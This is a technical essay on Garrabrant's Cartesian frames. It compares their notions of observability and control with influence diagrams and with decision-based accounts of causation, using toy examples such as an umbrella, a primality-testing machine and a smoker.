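So the bystander observes everything and the all-powerful agent observes nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this may seem counter-intuitive, since one would rather call the bystander powerless and blind, and the all-powerful agent all-knowing. Garrabrant answers that the theory is about choices, so the nearest thing it has to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on. The bystander has only one option, so its only conditional plan is "do this if S, otherwise do this", which it can carry out for every S. The all-powerful agent has so many options that, for any event it might try to condition on, it could adopt the plan of making the event false if it is true and true if it is false, which is impossible to carry out.

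The reply explains the definition, but it doesn't make "observe" a good word for the bystander. Under this definition, a stone observes every event in its table because it has only one option. Suppose a blindfolded woman has an umbrella glued to her hand. An influence diagram would show a decision with one possible action and no information link, while rain is observable in the frame with the single row u. This difference doesn't affect what she can do, since she would have only one policy even with the link. "Can condition on" describes both cases accurately, but "observe" can mislead unless the agent has options that differ.

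The word is less troublesome for the all-powerful agent. If she decides the weather herself, she can learn only what she has already decided by looking out of the window. She may well know that it is raining, but she doesn't need to find that out to choose.

The definition can also be too strict. In the third line of the table that added options one at a time, she has u, n and u↔r. She can carry the umbrella exactly when it rains, which most people would take as good evidence that she can see the rain. She fails the test because she doesn't have the option of carrying it only in the sun. Shah calls observability a "very black-or-white criterion" because one missing option is enough to defeat it. One of Garrabrant's stated aims was to make notions such as input easier to approximate, and this definition doesn't do that by itself.

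*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions a more flexible notion than observability but sets it aside for simplicity. An agent can *distinguish* two events S and T that cannot both happen if, for any options a and b, it has an option that acts as a where S holds, as b where T holds, and as one or the other everywhere else. Someone looking through a dirty window might be able to tell a downpour from sunshine but mistake drizzle sometimes for one and sometimes for the other. She can then distinguish a downpour from sunshine, although neither is observable to her. Observability is the special case in which T is "not S", so one of the two events always happens.

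### Objections and corrections

Shah liked the theory, mainly because people in AI safety had long talked about where to draw the line around an agent without a good formal way to compare the answers. The idea that observation needs all the control to be in the environment was also new to Shah. But the newsletter warns readers not to expect a result that would let them find agents by looking at a neural network. A frame describes agency from the inside, once the modeller has decided to treat something as making choices.

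Shah illustrates this with a deliberately unnatural agent, the Earth's atmosphere. It "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer, and can prevent it from being hot, but it controls nothing. The definitions all apply to the atmosphere, even though nobody thinks it is an agent. The mouse experiments of Kenton and colleagues would exclude it, because it wouldn't change its behaviour if trapping sunlight had different effects. A Cartesian frame has no such test, so free choice is an assumption of the theory, much as a decision node is an assumption of a diagram.

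A reader of the original post raised a harder problem about what the worlds can be. If every cell of a table holds a different world, the table only records which row and column came up, so an interesting frame needs some different pairs to lead to the same world. The microscopic laws of physics don't merge different states, so W has to be a simplified description of the physical world. The reader suspected that the modeller would have to tailor this description to the agent.

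The objection is central to the definition, because observing depends entirely on repeated worlds. Suppose no world appears twice, a and b are different options, and S contains some columns but not others. For S to be observable, some option must match a in the columns in S and b in the columns outside it. This option shares a world with a, so it must be a, and it shares a world with b, so it must also be b. Since a and b are different, no such option exists and S is not observable. In the umbrella story, u and u↔r both lead to ur when it rains. If the worlds also recorded her intentions, say as traces in her brain, the two options would lead to different worlds, and rain would stop being observable even though she looks out of the window exactly as before.

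Garrabrant accepts this dependence, and the outline of the later posts describes observability as a function of the observer, the observed and the level of description. This position is consistent, but it loses part of the theory's promised advantage. The modeller no longer has to decide which events are inputs, but has to decide how much detail the worlds include, and that decision can determine what the agent observes.

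Ramana Kumar found an outright mistake while formalising the theory in higher-order logic, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It concerned the *sum* of two frames, written C ⊕ D, in which the agent first chooses which of two games to play. The environment must be ready for either, so each column of the sum is a pair of columns, one from each game. Apart from degenerate cases, the agent can ensure an event in the sum exactly when it can ensure it in one of the games. Garrabrant had claimed that the same holds for controllable events. Kumar's counterexample has just two worlds, x and y:

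| | Rows | Ensurable | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | (y, x) and (x, x) | {x}, W | none |
| **D** | (x, y) and (y, y) | {y}, W | none |
| **C ⊕ D** | (y, y, x, x), (x, x, x, x), (x, y, x, y), (y, y, y, y) | {x}, {y}, W | {x}, {y} |

In C the agent can guarantee x but not y, and in D it can guarantee y but not x. An agent that can pick the game can guarantee either one, so it controls x even though it doesn't control x in either game alone. Garrabrant deleted the claim, blamed the mistake on the danger of proofs marked "trivial", and explained that early versions of the theory had dealt only with ensurable events. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem that observable and controllable events are disjoint, because the proof of that theorem doesn't use sums.

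## Whether an observable event is an information link

In the umbrella story, rain is observable exactly when the diagram has an arrow from Weather to Umbrella. But one cannot generally read the information links off a table by listing its observable events, because a link starts from a variable and an event is a set of worlds. For example, someone who can see both the sky and a thermometer can condition on "rainy or cold", but few modellers would draw a separate node for that event. For a single decision, the observable events correspond exactly to all of the decision's parents taken together. This result is derived below from the definitions of Cartesian frames and influence diagrams and is not a theorem from the literature.

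### The correspondence for one decision

Take a structural influence model with one decision and at least two actions, and translate it into a frame as before, with worlds that record every variable, including the decision. Because an influence diagram has no loops, the decision cannot affect its own parents. Within a column, the parents therefore have the same values in every row. The correspondence is then:

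*An event S is observable exactly when the values of the decision's parents determine, for every world that occurs in the table, whether that world is in S.*

S is observable if someone who knew only the parents' values could always tell whether S holds. Including or excluding worlds that occur in no cell does not affect whether S is observable.

For one direction, suppose that the parents' values determine whether S holds. Given any two policies a and b, let c act as a for the combinations of parent values for which S holds, and as b for the others. Then c also gives one action for each combination, so it is one of the rows. In a column where S holds, c and a choose the same action under the same noise, so every variable takes the same value and c leads to the same world as a. In the other columns, c leads to the same world as b. So c follows the plan "a if S, otherwise b", and S is observable.

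For the other direction, suppose S is observable. By the column lemma, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose two columns have the same parent values x, but one lies inside S and the other outside. Let a be the constant policy "always carry" and b the constant policy "never carry". Because S is observable, some policy c follows the plan "a if S, otherwise b". In the column inside S, c leads to the same world as a. She carries the umbrella in that world, so c must give "carry" for x. In the column outside S, c leads to the same world as b, so c must give "don't carry" for x. A policy gives only one action for x, so there is no such c. Columns with the same parent values therefore lie on the same side of S.

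The proof depends on each of its assumptions. With only one action, all the rows would be identical and every event would be observable, as it was for the bystander. If the worlds left out the decision, a and b might lead to the same world, and the contradiction would disappear. The splicing step also requires every function of the parents to be available as a policy, which influence diagrams guarantee but frames don't. If k combinations of parent values occur, a yes-or-no decision gives 2ᵏ distinct rows. Three is not a power of two, so the table with the three options u, n and u↔r can't come from any diagram with only that decision.

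There are also 2ᵏ observable events, not counting variations in worlds that never occur. In C₂, k is 2, so there are four rows and four observable events. In the textbook's problem with three possible forecasts, k is 3, so there are eight of each.

### The information without the arrows

The smallest non-empty observable events correspond one to one to the combinations of parent values that occur. A list of observable events is therefore enough to work out which situations the agent can tell apart when she chooses, but not which variables give her that information.

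Suppose there is a rain gauge outside the window that is always right. A modeller could draw a link into Umbrella from the weather, from the gauge, or from both:

| Parents of Umbrella | Policies | Distinct rows | Smallest observable events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | 4 | rain, sun |
| Gauge | 4 | 4 | rain, sun |
| Weather and Gauge | 16 | 4 | rain, sun |

With both parents, a policy must give an action for four combinations, but rain with a dry gauge and sun with a wet one never occur. A policy's actions for these two don't affect any cell, so the sixteen policies fall into four groups of four identical rows. After identical rows are merged, all three diagrams give the same table. To keep the agent from knowing about the rain, a designer would have to remove both links, but the table doesn't show that there are two.

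The three tables differ if the gauge is wrong in even one column, however unlikely that column is. If there is a column where it rains and the gauge stays dry, a woman who sees only the gauge can't condition on rain, a woman who sees only the sky can't condition on the gauge, and a woman who sees both can condition on either. So the table leaves the arrows undetermined only when the gauge matches the rain in every column. An experimenter could also distinguish the three diagrams by jamming the gauge, but the original table has no column for that.

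### A forecast that can be wrong

Now replace the gauge with a forecast that is sometimes wrong. Before going out, she hears "rain" or "sun", and she doesn't look outside. A world now has three letters: u or n for the umbrella, R or S for the forecast, and r or s for the weather. So uRs is the world in which she carries the umbrella because or although the forecast was rain, and the day turns out sunny. Her policy can depend only on the forecast, which gives four rows, and the two forecasts combine with the two kinds of weather to give four columns:

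| F | R, r | R, s | S, r | S, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always carry** | uRr | uRs | uSr | uSs |
| **never carry** | nRr | nRs | nSr | nSs |
| **carry if the forecast is rain** | uRr | uRs | nSr | nSs |
| **carry if the forecast is sun** | nRr | nRs | uSr | uSs |

The forecast is observable, because for any two rows there is a row that copies one of them in the first two columns and the other in the last two. As in the textbook's version, rain is not observable, because the table has no row uRr, nRs, uSr, nSs. Both results agree with the correspondence, since Forecast is the only parent. Rain is not observable even if the forecast is right 99 times in 100.

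The result changes if the worlds don't record the forecast. Deleting the middle letter everywhere gives a second table:

| F′ | R, r | R, s | S, r | S, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always carry** | ur | us | ur | us |
| **never carry** | nr | ns | nr | ns |
| **carry if the forecast is rain** | ur | us | nr | ns |
| **carry if the forecast is sun** | nr | ns | ur | us |

No two rows are identical, so she still has four different options. But the forecast is no longer an event, because no set of these worlds contains every world in the first two columns and none in the last two. By the column lemma, the only candidates for observable events are rain, sun, ∅ and W, and rain is not observable for the same reason as before. So she observes only the trivial events.

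She gains no ensurable events either, because each of the two new rows contains all four worlds and so ensures only W. All four lists for F′ are the same as for C₁, where she has no forecast. Someone who compared only the lists would conclude that the forecast was useless to her.

The table still shows the forecast, since the rows of F′ have the same pattern as those of F. A definition could capture this by using sets of columns instead of sets of worlds. She would observe a set of columns if, for any two options, some option copies the first in those columns and the second in the rest. In F′, this holds for the first two columns together but fails for the two rainy columns. Under such a definition, the worlds would need to record only the decision, not what she sees. However, columns belong to one frame, while many frames can share the same worlds. A set of columns in the player's table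 has no meaning in the team's, so one couldn't ask whether the team observes what the player observes.

### Adding a link by multiplying tables

Another definition of observability, which also shows what an information link does to a table, uses two operations. To *assume* an event S is to keep all the rows but only the columns that lie wholly inside S. The *product* of two frames, written C & D, is a frame in which the environment decides which of the two games, C or D, the agent will play. The agent must have a plan for each, so each row of the product pairs a row of C with a row of D. The columns are those of C followed by those of D.

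Start with C₁, where she doesn't look. Assuming rain leaves one column, with entries ur and nr. Assuming sun leaves the other, with entries us and ns. Garrabrant multiplies these two small tables as an example of a product:

| Plan for the rain game | Plan for the sun game | Result in rain, in sun | Row of C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | carry | ur, us | u |
| don't carry | don't carry | nr, ns | n |
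| carry | don't carry | ur, ns | u↔r |
| don't carry | carry | nr, us | u↔s |

Splitting C₁ by the weather and multiplying the pieces gives C₂, the table in which she looks first. These steps add the missing information link.

This works for any yes-or-no variable X that the decision doesn't affect. After the modeller draws a link from X, a policy must give an action for every combination of values of X and the old parents. Such a policy is a pair of old policies, one for when X is "yes" and one for when X is "no", and these pairs are the rows of the product. In the forecast table F, splitting along rain gives two tables with four rows each, so their product has 16 rows. This product is the table for a woman who hears the forecast and also looks out of the window. A variable with three values needs a product of three tables.

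The table F′ is C₁ multiplied by itself. Whichever forecast she hears, she faces the same game as she would without one, and she can plan separately for the two forecasts. A woman who tosses a coin and watches how it lands would also have the table F′.

Applying the construction to C₂ changes nothing once we merge identical rows, because the agent can already plan separately for rain and sun. This gives the alternative definition: *S is observable in C exactly when C is biextensionally equivalent to the product of two frames, C with S assumed and C with "not S" assumed.* Garrabrant proves that this agrees with the original definition, and interprets it as splitting the agent into two, one who chooses what to do given a promise that S will hold and one who chooses given a promise that it won't. In diagram terms, S is observable if drawing a link from S would not let the agent do anything new.

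The construction fails, as it should, if S depends on the agent's choice. For example, let S be the event that she is carrying the umbrella. Each column of C₁ contains one world with the umbrella and one without, so no column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Assuming S and assuming its complement therefore each remove every column, and the product has rows but no columns. To represent this observation, an influence diagram would need an arrow from Umbrella to itself, but influence diagrams can't contain loops.

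Garrabrant eventually collected eight equivalent definitions of observability, some with an added exemption for frames with no options. Two of them check whether the frame stays the same when the event is moved into the agent's control and back out again. If the agent in C₂ also gets to choose the weather, the result after merging is C₅, the table of the all-powerful agent. Handing the weather back to the environment gives C₂ again, because the agent can still make her other choice depend on it. C₁ also becomes C₅ when the agent takes over the weather, but handing it back gives C₂, not C₁. Rain wasn't observable in C₁, because the round trip added a link.

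Another pair of definitions replaces the product with a team. In the umbrella story, one member's choice about the umbrella has no effect on sunny days, and the other's has no effect on rainy days. Together they can do everything that the woman in C₂ can do. Each member is guaranteed that their choice makes no difference in the other case, but isn't promised anything about the weather. Garrabrant calls this view "updateless", because observing something doesn't require the agent to dismiss the worlds where it is false. The two views are equivalent for exact observation, but Garrabrant prefers the team for approximate observation, since a member could have a very small effect on the other days, whereas it is less clear what it would mean for a promise to nearly hold. A good forecast seems like a natural case for this idea, but Garrabrant didn't develop it into a definition.

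### A meteor that nobody sees

The correspondence assumed that every world records a decision. Garrabrant gives an example in which one of them doesn't. She looks at the weather before choosing, as in C₂, but there is a third environment state in which a meteor strikes and she is never born. The world m records neither an umbrella nor the weather:

| C₃ | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
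| **n** | nr | ns | m |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u↔s** | nr | us | m |

By the definition, she can observe whether the meteor strikes. All four rows have the same entry in the last column, so any row fits any plan there, and the only remaining test is whether she can do as she likes in the other columns. This doesn't depend on her seeing the weather. Removing the two lower rows, so that she never looks outside, makes rain unobservable but leaves the meteor observable.

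No modeller would draw an information link from Meteor to Umbrella, since there is nobody to receive the information. The second half of the proof fails in this table because "carry" and "don't carry" lead to the same world in the last column. This mismatch doesn't matter for her choice. What she chooses makes no difference if the meteor strikes, so she can plan as if it won't, and would gain nothing from a warning. But the definition doesn't distinguish between being able to condition on an event and having no need to.

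The meteor also takes away all her control. She can ensure "umbrella or meteor" but can't prevent it, and she can prevent "umbrella and no meteor" but can't ensure it. If we assume that no meteor strikes, we delete the last column and get back C₂, with its four controllable events.

The same thing can happen without a catastrophe. Suppose that she doesn't look outside, and that the worlds record only whether the day is sunny and, if it rains, whether she gets wet:

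| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **carry** | dry in the rain | sunny day |
| **don't carry** | wet | sunny day |

Sunshine is now observable to a woman who never looks at the sky, because this description of a sunny day is the same whether or not she has an umbrella. Carrying it only in the sun therefore has the same effects as never carrying it, and carrying it only in the rain has the same effects as always carrying it. Before treating an observable event as an information link, one has to check that the description of every world includes the agent's choice.

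### When finding out leaves a trace

Omitting the forecast from the worlds left no event to observe, while omitting the umbrella from the sunny worlds made sunshine observable. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in Garrabrant's series, studies such changes of description in general. Suppose a function p assigns to each detailed world in W a less detailed one in V, and every world in V comes from at least one in W. Then V is a *coarse* version of W, and replacing each entry a·e with p(a·e) gives the coarse frame. This frame keeps every row and column, though some may become identical.

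Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild give an example in which an agent may ask for chocolate. Chocolate may or may not be available, and the fruit she otherwise gets is an apple or an orange, so the table has four columns. If the worlds record only how much she enjoys her snack, and she likes both fruits equally, the four columns merge into two. Garrabrant and his coauthors link coarse descriptions to the decision theorist Leonard Savage's "small worlds" problem, the problem of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description is also best in a more detailed one.

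For observation, there is a guarantee in one direction only. Suppose that the coarse worlds still settle whether S holds. If S is observable in the detailed frame, it is also observable in the coarse one, because options that lead to the same detailed world also lead to the same coarse world. The converse is false. The counterexample in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* is a machine that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer uses a lot of energy and makes the machine hot. The first letter of a world is P or N, for a prime or non-prime number. The second is A or I, for an accurate or inaccurate answer, and the third is H or C, for a hot or cool machine. The machine has six options:

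| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | PAH | NAH |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | PIH | NIH |
| **don't compute, say "prime"** | PAC | NIC |
| **don't compute, say "not prime"** | PIC | NAC |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | PAH | NIH |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | PIH | NAH |

If we ignore heat by deleting the third letter, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows cover every way of choosing PA or PI from the first column and NA or NI from the second, so primality is observable, as in C₂. With heat included, primality is not observable. For the two options that don't compute, the definition requires a row that matches the first option if the number is prime and the second if it isn't. That row would be PAC, NAC, but it is missing because the machine can't always answer correctly and stay cool.

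The example supports Garrabrant's point that what an agent observes depends on the level of description, but "observe" is again an awkward word. The machine can find out whether the number is prime even with a thermometer in the room. The detailed table shows that it can't act on the answer without leaving a trace in the world. Observability in Garrabrant's sense requires that conditioning on a fact leave no such trace, which is a stronger requirement than access to the fact.

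An influence diagram has a different difficulty with the machine. The natural drawing has a chance node Number, a decision Answer with the values "prime" and "not prime", and a link from Number to Answer. This matches the coarse table, but the drawing has no good place for a node Heat. Given a prime number, a machine that computes and a machine that simply says "prime" produce the same answer, but only the one that computes gets hot. Heat therefore depends on the policy, and an ordinary arrow out of Answer can carry only the action.

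Heat provably can't be an ordinary chance node added to the end of the diagram. The value of such a node depends on the variables already there and on new noise. In the table, each setting of the noise assigns "hot" or "cool" to each of the four coarse worlds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 settings, and the environment chooses one. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* uses the same construction to get from a coarse description back to a detailed one. Adding such a node can't destroy observability, because if two options lead to the same coarse world in some column, the noise gives that world the same temperature in both cases, and the options still match. Primality would therefore remain observable if Heat were an ordinary node, but it isn't observable in the machine's actual table.

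The modeller can repair the diagram by treating the computation as a decision of its own:

```
(Number) ------> (Result) ------> [Answer]
                    ^
                    |
                [Compute] ------> (Heat)
```

Result is "prime" or "not prime" if the machine computes, and blank if it doesn't. Answer has a link from Result but none from Number. The textbook's choice of whether to check for smoke before calling the fire department has the same structure. Compute has two values and Answer has 2³ = 8 policies, which makes 16 rows. Merging identical rows leaves the six in the table above, four for a machine that computes and two for one that doesn't. Wasting energy is now represented as computing and then ignoring the result. Primality is not observable in the frame, and Number is not a parent of either decision in the diagram.

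A modeller who wants to keep a single decision could use Kenton and colleagues' mechanised graphs and draw an arrow from the rule for Answer to the rule for Heat. A machine that heats up when it thinks is then one of the cases where, according to them, an ordinary influence diagram is unreliable.

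## Whether a controllable event is one the agent can intervene on

In an influence diagram, information links run into a decision, and the arrows out of it lead to what it affects. The nearest notion to affecting in a Cartesian frame is control, which is much stronger. A third account, which reads causal arrows directly off a table, helps show how much stronger. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) set out to define cause in terms of decisions, starting from the same kind of table that Garrabrant used twenty-five years later.

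### Causes from Savage's table

Pearl's causal models take for granted what Heckerman and Shachter call *atomic interventions*, actions that set one variable and affect everything else only through it. Heckerman and Shachter object that we must already know something about causes to tell whether an action is atomic. Suppose we want to know whether being wealthy makes a certain man happy, and all we can do is give him a large sum of stolen money and tell him it is stolen. If he doesn't care where his money comes from, the gift is an atomic intervention on his wealth. If, like most people, he does care, the gift is not atomic, because it also affects his happiness directly.

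They therefore begin with three notions from Savage's decision theory: acts, states of the world and consequences. Each act and state together give one consequence. In Savage's example, a man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish making the omelette. He has to decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be bad:

| | Good egg | Bad egg |
|---|---|---|
| **break it into the bowl** | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
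| **break it into a saucer first** | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| **throw it away** | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

This is a frame with three rows and two columns. The man controls whether there is a saucer to wash. He can ensure that there is an omelette by choosing either of the last two options, but he can't prevent one, because an egg that he breaks into the bowl may be good. Although he can use the saucer to inspect the egg, "the egg is good" is not observable, since all six cells hold different worlds. Inspecting the egg leaves a trace, just as computing heats the machine.

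A column is a function that gives a world for each option, such as "he gets cancer if he smokes and not otherwise". The columns here have familiar names, though columns usually don't. With *a* options and *c* possible consequences, there are at most *cᵃ* different columns.

A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every environment state, it takes the same value whatever is chosen. Write X(w) for the value of X in the world w. Then X is unresponsive if

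X(a·e) = X(b·e) for all a, b ∈ A and all e ∈ E

and *responsive* if this fails for some pair of options in some column. An event is unresponsive exactly when every column lies wholly inside it or wholly outside it. By the column lemma, then, every observable event is unresponsive.

Heckerman and Shachter (2013) had already drawn this conclusion, without defining observation, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a reprint of a 1994 conference paper. They argue that a decision maker can't observe a responsive variable before she chooses, because it is to some degree under her control. They add that even a clairvoyant couldn't report its value beforehand. The cook can count the eggs in the bowl before choosing, but Heckerman and Shachter treat the number of eggs before the choice and the number afterwards as two different variables, and only the second responds to the choice. They also hold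 that any unresponsive variable can be observed, at least in principle. A frame is more specific, because its rows determine whether a particular agent does observe the variable.

### Twelve kinds of patient

Their main example is a doctor who recommends for or against a treatment. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not be cured. There are two options and four outcomes, so there are 4² = 16 possible columns. The table below lists twelve of them down the side, which makes it a frame turned on its side:

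| Kind of patient | Doctor recommends it | Doctor advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| complier, helped | taken, cured | not taken, not cured |
| complier, hurt | taken, not cured | not taken, cured |
| complier, always cured | taken, cured | not taken, cured |
| complier, never cured | taken, not cured | not taken, not cured |
| defier, helped | not taken, not cured | taken, cured |
| defier, hurt | not taken, cured | taken, not cured |
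| defier, always cured | not taken, cured | taken, cured |
| defier, never cured | not taken, not cured | taken, not cured |
| always takes it, cured | taken, cured | taken, cured |
| always takes it, not cured | taken, not cured | taken, not cured |
| never takes it, cured | not taken, cured | not taken, cured |
| never takes it, not cured | not taken, not cured | not taken, not cured |

The four missing columns are for patients whose decision about the treatment doesn't depend on the doctor's advice but whose recovery does. One such patient would take the treatment regardless and recover only if the doctor had recommended it. By leaving these columns out, the modeller assumes that the advice affects recovery only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment.

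Heckerman and Shachter express this assumption with a weaker notion. X is *unresponsive in states limited by Y* if, in every column, any two options that give Y the same value also give X the same value. The last four rows of the table are the only ones where the patient does the same thing whatever the doctor says, and in those rows the recommendation doesn't affect whether he is cured either. So Cured is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by Taken.

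A set of variables C then *causes* X with respect to a decision if X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by C, and dropping any variable from C would make this false. Taken is therefore a cause of Cured with respect to the recommendation. The recommendation is also a cause of Cured, because nothing is left to vary once the decision is held fixed. If the four missing columns were possible, Taken would no longer be a cause of Cured. In this example, the missing columns correspond to the missing direct arrow from Recommendation to Cured.

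An ordinary influence diagram might still include an arrow from Recommendation to Cured. Suppose a gene affects both how people react to advice and how they react to the treatment. Patients who take the treatment on the doctor's recommendation are compliers or people who always take it, while those who take it against her advice are defiers or people who always take it. If the two groups recover at different rates, the recommendation helps predict Cured even when we know who took the treatment, so the diagram needs the arrow.

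Heckerman and Shachter solve this by putting the diagram into *canonical form*. Every chance node that responds to the decision must be a descendant of it, and every chance node that is a descendant must be a fixed function of its parents. The uncertainty moves into *mapping variables*, which record how one variable depends on others. The mapping variable for Taken has four values, one each for compliers, defiers, people who always take the treatment and people who never do. The one for Cured also has four, for how recovery depends on the advice:

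```
(How he reacts to advice) ------> (Taken) <------+
            |                                    |
            |                            [Recommendation]
            v                                    |
(How advice affects recovery) --> (Cured) <------+
```

This is the same arrangement as the structural influence model used to translate diagrams into frames, with mapping variables in place of noise, except that mapping variables need not be independent. Here they can't be. For example, if someone always takes the treatment, their recovery can't depend on the advice. Restrictions of this kind remove four of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of the two mapping variables, which leaves the twelve columns.

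Canonical form also allows questions about what would have happened. Suppose that the doctor recommended the treatment, and the patient took it and recovered. Three columns fit these facts: a complier whom the treatment helped, a complier who always recovers, and someone who always takes the treatment and recovers. If the doctor had advised against the treatment, the patient would have stayed ill in the first case and recovered in the other two. The chance that he would have recovered depends on the probabilities of these columns.

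By this definition, what counts as a cause depends on what the decision maker can do. The doctor's advice can't change the patient's genes, and Heckerman and Shachter prove that a variable the decision doesn't affect is never among the causes of anything. Genes become a possible cause once the doctor has a further decision that alters them, such as retroviral therapy. Heckerman and Shachter allow such decisions to be imaginary. In a frame, the extra decision adds rows and makes the genes responsive, so the agent of the larger frame can no longer observe them.

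The doctor affects whether the patient takes the treatment and whether he recovers, but she controls neither. Each of her options can lead to all four outcomes, so she can ensure only the trivial event.

### Causing cancer without controlling it

The gap between affecting and controlling is easier to see in a smaller table. Heckerman and Shachter consider a smoker who decides whether to continue or quit, with cancer or no cancer as the result:

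| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **continue** | cancer | no cancer | cancer | no cancer |
| **quit** | no cancer | no cancer | cancer | cancer |

In column 1 the smoker gets cancer only if he continues smoking, in column 2 he never does, in column 3 he gets it either way, and in column 4 he gets it only if he quits. Because of columns 1 and 4, cancer is responsive and smoking is a cause of it. But each row contains both outcomes, so he can neither ensure nor prevent cancer. He can't observe it either, because column 1 has one world inside the event and one outside. If the worlds also include whether he smokes, he controls that event, but the results for cancer stay the same.

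The result depends on which columns the modeller thinks possible:

| Columns in the table | Can he ensure cancer? | Can he prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, by continuing | yes, by quitting |
| 1 and 2 | no | yes, by quitting |
| 1 and 3 | yes, by continuing | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | no | no |
| 1 and 4 | no | no |

Smoking causes cancer in every line of this table. In the fourth line, which is closest to what most people believe, some smokers stay healthy, some non-smokers fall ill, and smoking doesn't protect anyone. The smoker has no control over whether he gets cancer in that case, but he still has a good reason to quit. Of the fifteen ways to choose one or more of the four columns, twelve make cancer responsive, and only two, column 1 alone and column 4 alone, make it controllable.

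Control requires every column to be mixed, as in the proof that nobody observes what they control, while responsiveness requires only one mixed column. This difference explains why adding column 2 or 3 destroys control, but not the last line of the table, where both columns are mixed and he still has no control.

This last case has the structure of matching pennies, a game in which two players each put down a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. Heckerman and Shachter use a version in which someone bets on the toss of a coin:

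| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| **bet heads** | win | lose |
| **bet tails** | lose | win |

The bet makes a difference in both columns, but neither row guarantees a win or a loss. The umbrella story contains the same table. In C₁, whether the agent's choice suits the weather depends on both the choice and the weather. She controls it only in C₂, where she looks outside first. A gambler who could see the coin before betting would likewise control whether he wins.

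If the coin is fair, an ordinary influence diagram with only the nodes Bet and Win needs no arrow between them, because either bet wins with probability one half. Heckerman and Shachter conclude that an ordinary diagram can lack an arrow between a cause and its effect. Canonical form requires an arrow wherever a variable responds to the decision.

They also use the bet to show that causation can run in both directions. Let Match record whether the coin agrees with the bet. If the bettor wins exactly when they agree, then Match and Win each cause the other with respect to the bet. Suppose instead that whoever tosses the coin may cheat, which adds columns in which the bettor loses whichever way he bets. In those columns Win has the same value for both bets but Match does not, so Win no longer causes Match. Match still causes Win, because no column gives Match the same value for both bets. The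 table therefore determines the direction of an arrow between two variables without any information about time, provided that the worlds record both variables.

What does a diagram need for control? Take a frame that comes from a structural influence model, and suppose that no directed path of arrows leads from the decision to X. The model then computes X from the noise alone, so X has the same value all the way down each column. No column is mixed for any event about X, and the agent controls no such event. A directed path is therefore necessary for control, but it is far from sufficient. In the following table, each condition follows from the one below it, given at least one column:

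| Condition on an event about X | Example that meets this condition but not the next |
|---|---|
| a directed path leads from the decision to X | an arrow whose function ignores the decision |
| at least one column is mixed | smoking and cancer |
| every column is mixed | the bet on a coin |
| the event is controllable | |

### A frame made of interventions

The rows, which so far have been policies for a decision, can also be interventions in a causal model. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, introduce *generalised structural-equations models* to handle systems that change continuously over time. Such a model is any rule that gives a set of outcomes for each combination of allowed intervention and context, where a context is a setting of the background variables. If every set contains exactly one outcome, the model is a Cartesian frame with interventions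 as rows and contexts as columns.

The one condition on the models is that X has the value x in every outcome of an intervention that sets X to x. If such an intervention is allowed, the event "X is x" is ensurable in the language of frames. If an intervention that sets X to a different value is also allowed, the event is controllable.

As an example, let Z be 1 if a light sensor is in the dark and 0 if it isn't, and let X be 1 if a lamp is on and 0 if it's off. Left alone, the lamp comes on when the sensor is in the dark, so X copies Z. Write 01 for the world in which Z is 0 and X is 1. Six possible interventions give these rows:

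| Intervention | Light outside | Dark outside |
|---|---|---|
| **set X to 0** | 00 | 10 |
| **set X to 1** | 01 | 11 |
| **X equals Z** | 00 | 11 |
| **X equals not Z** | 01 | 10 |
| **set Z to 0** | 00 | 00 |
| **set Z to 1** | 11 | 11 |

The third and fourth rows are *conditional interventions*, which set a variable to a value that depends on another variable. In the last two rows, the agent shines a torch on the sensor or covers it, and the lamp responds as usual. Adding the rows in order gives the following results:

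| Rows | Is Z observable? | Is Z controllable? | Number of controllable events |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first two | no | no | 2 |
| the first four | yes | no | 4 |
| the first five | no | no | 6 |
| all six | no | yes | 10 |

With two rows, the agent can switch the lamp on or off but doesn't look at the sensor. The table has the same pattern as C₁, and only X and its negation are controllable. Adding both conditional interventions turns it into C₂ and makes Z observable, but adding only one doesn't. Since X copies Z by default, "X equals Z" is the same row as doing nothing. An agent who can switch the lamp on, switch it off or leave it alone therefore has only the first three rows, and Z is not observable to her. Fixed settings of X can't make an earlier variable observable, even if the agent can also leave X alone. An information link from Z to X supplies all four rows.

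Shining a torch on the sensor has the same effect as seeding the clouds in the umbrella story. It puts the world 00 into the right-hand column. That column is now mixed, so Z is permanently unobservable. Z isn't controllable yet either. The agent can ensure that Z is 0 but can't prevent Z from being 0, because Z is 0 in all five rows when it's light outside. Once she can also cover the sensor, she controls Z.

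She loses an observation by gaining a torch, even though she can still look out of the window. As with the eggs, there are two variables, the darkness outside and the darkness at the sensor. If the worlds record both, the left-hand and right-hand columns each have three different worlds. An agent with all nine combinations as options observes whether it is dark outside and controls whether it is dark at the sensor. The six rows above leave out some of these combinations, such as "cover the sensor if it's light outside, and otherwise switch the lamp off".

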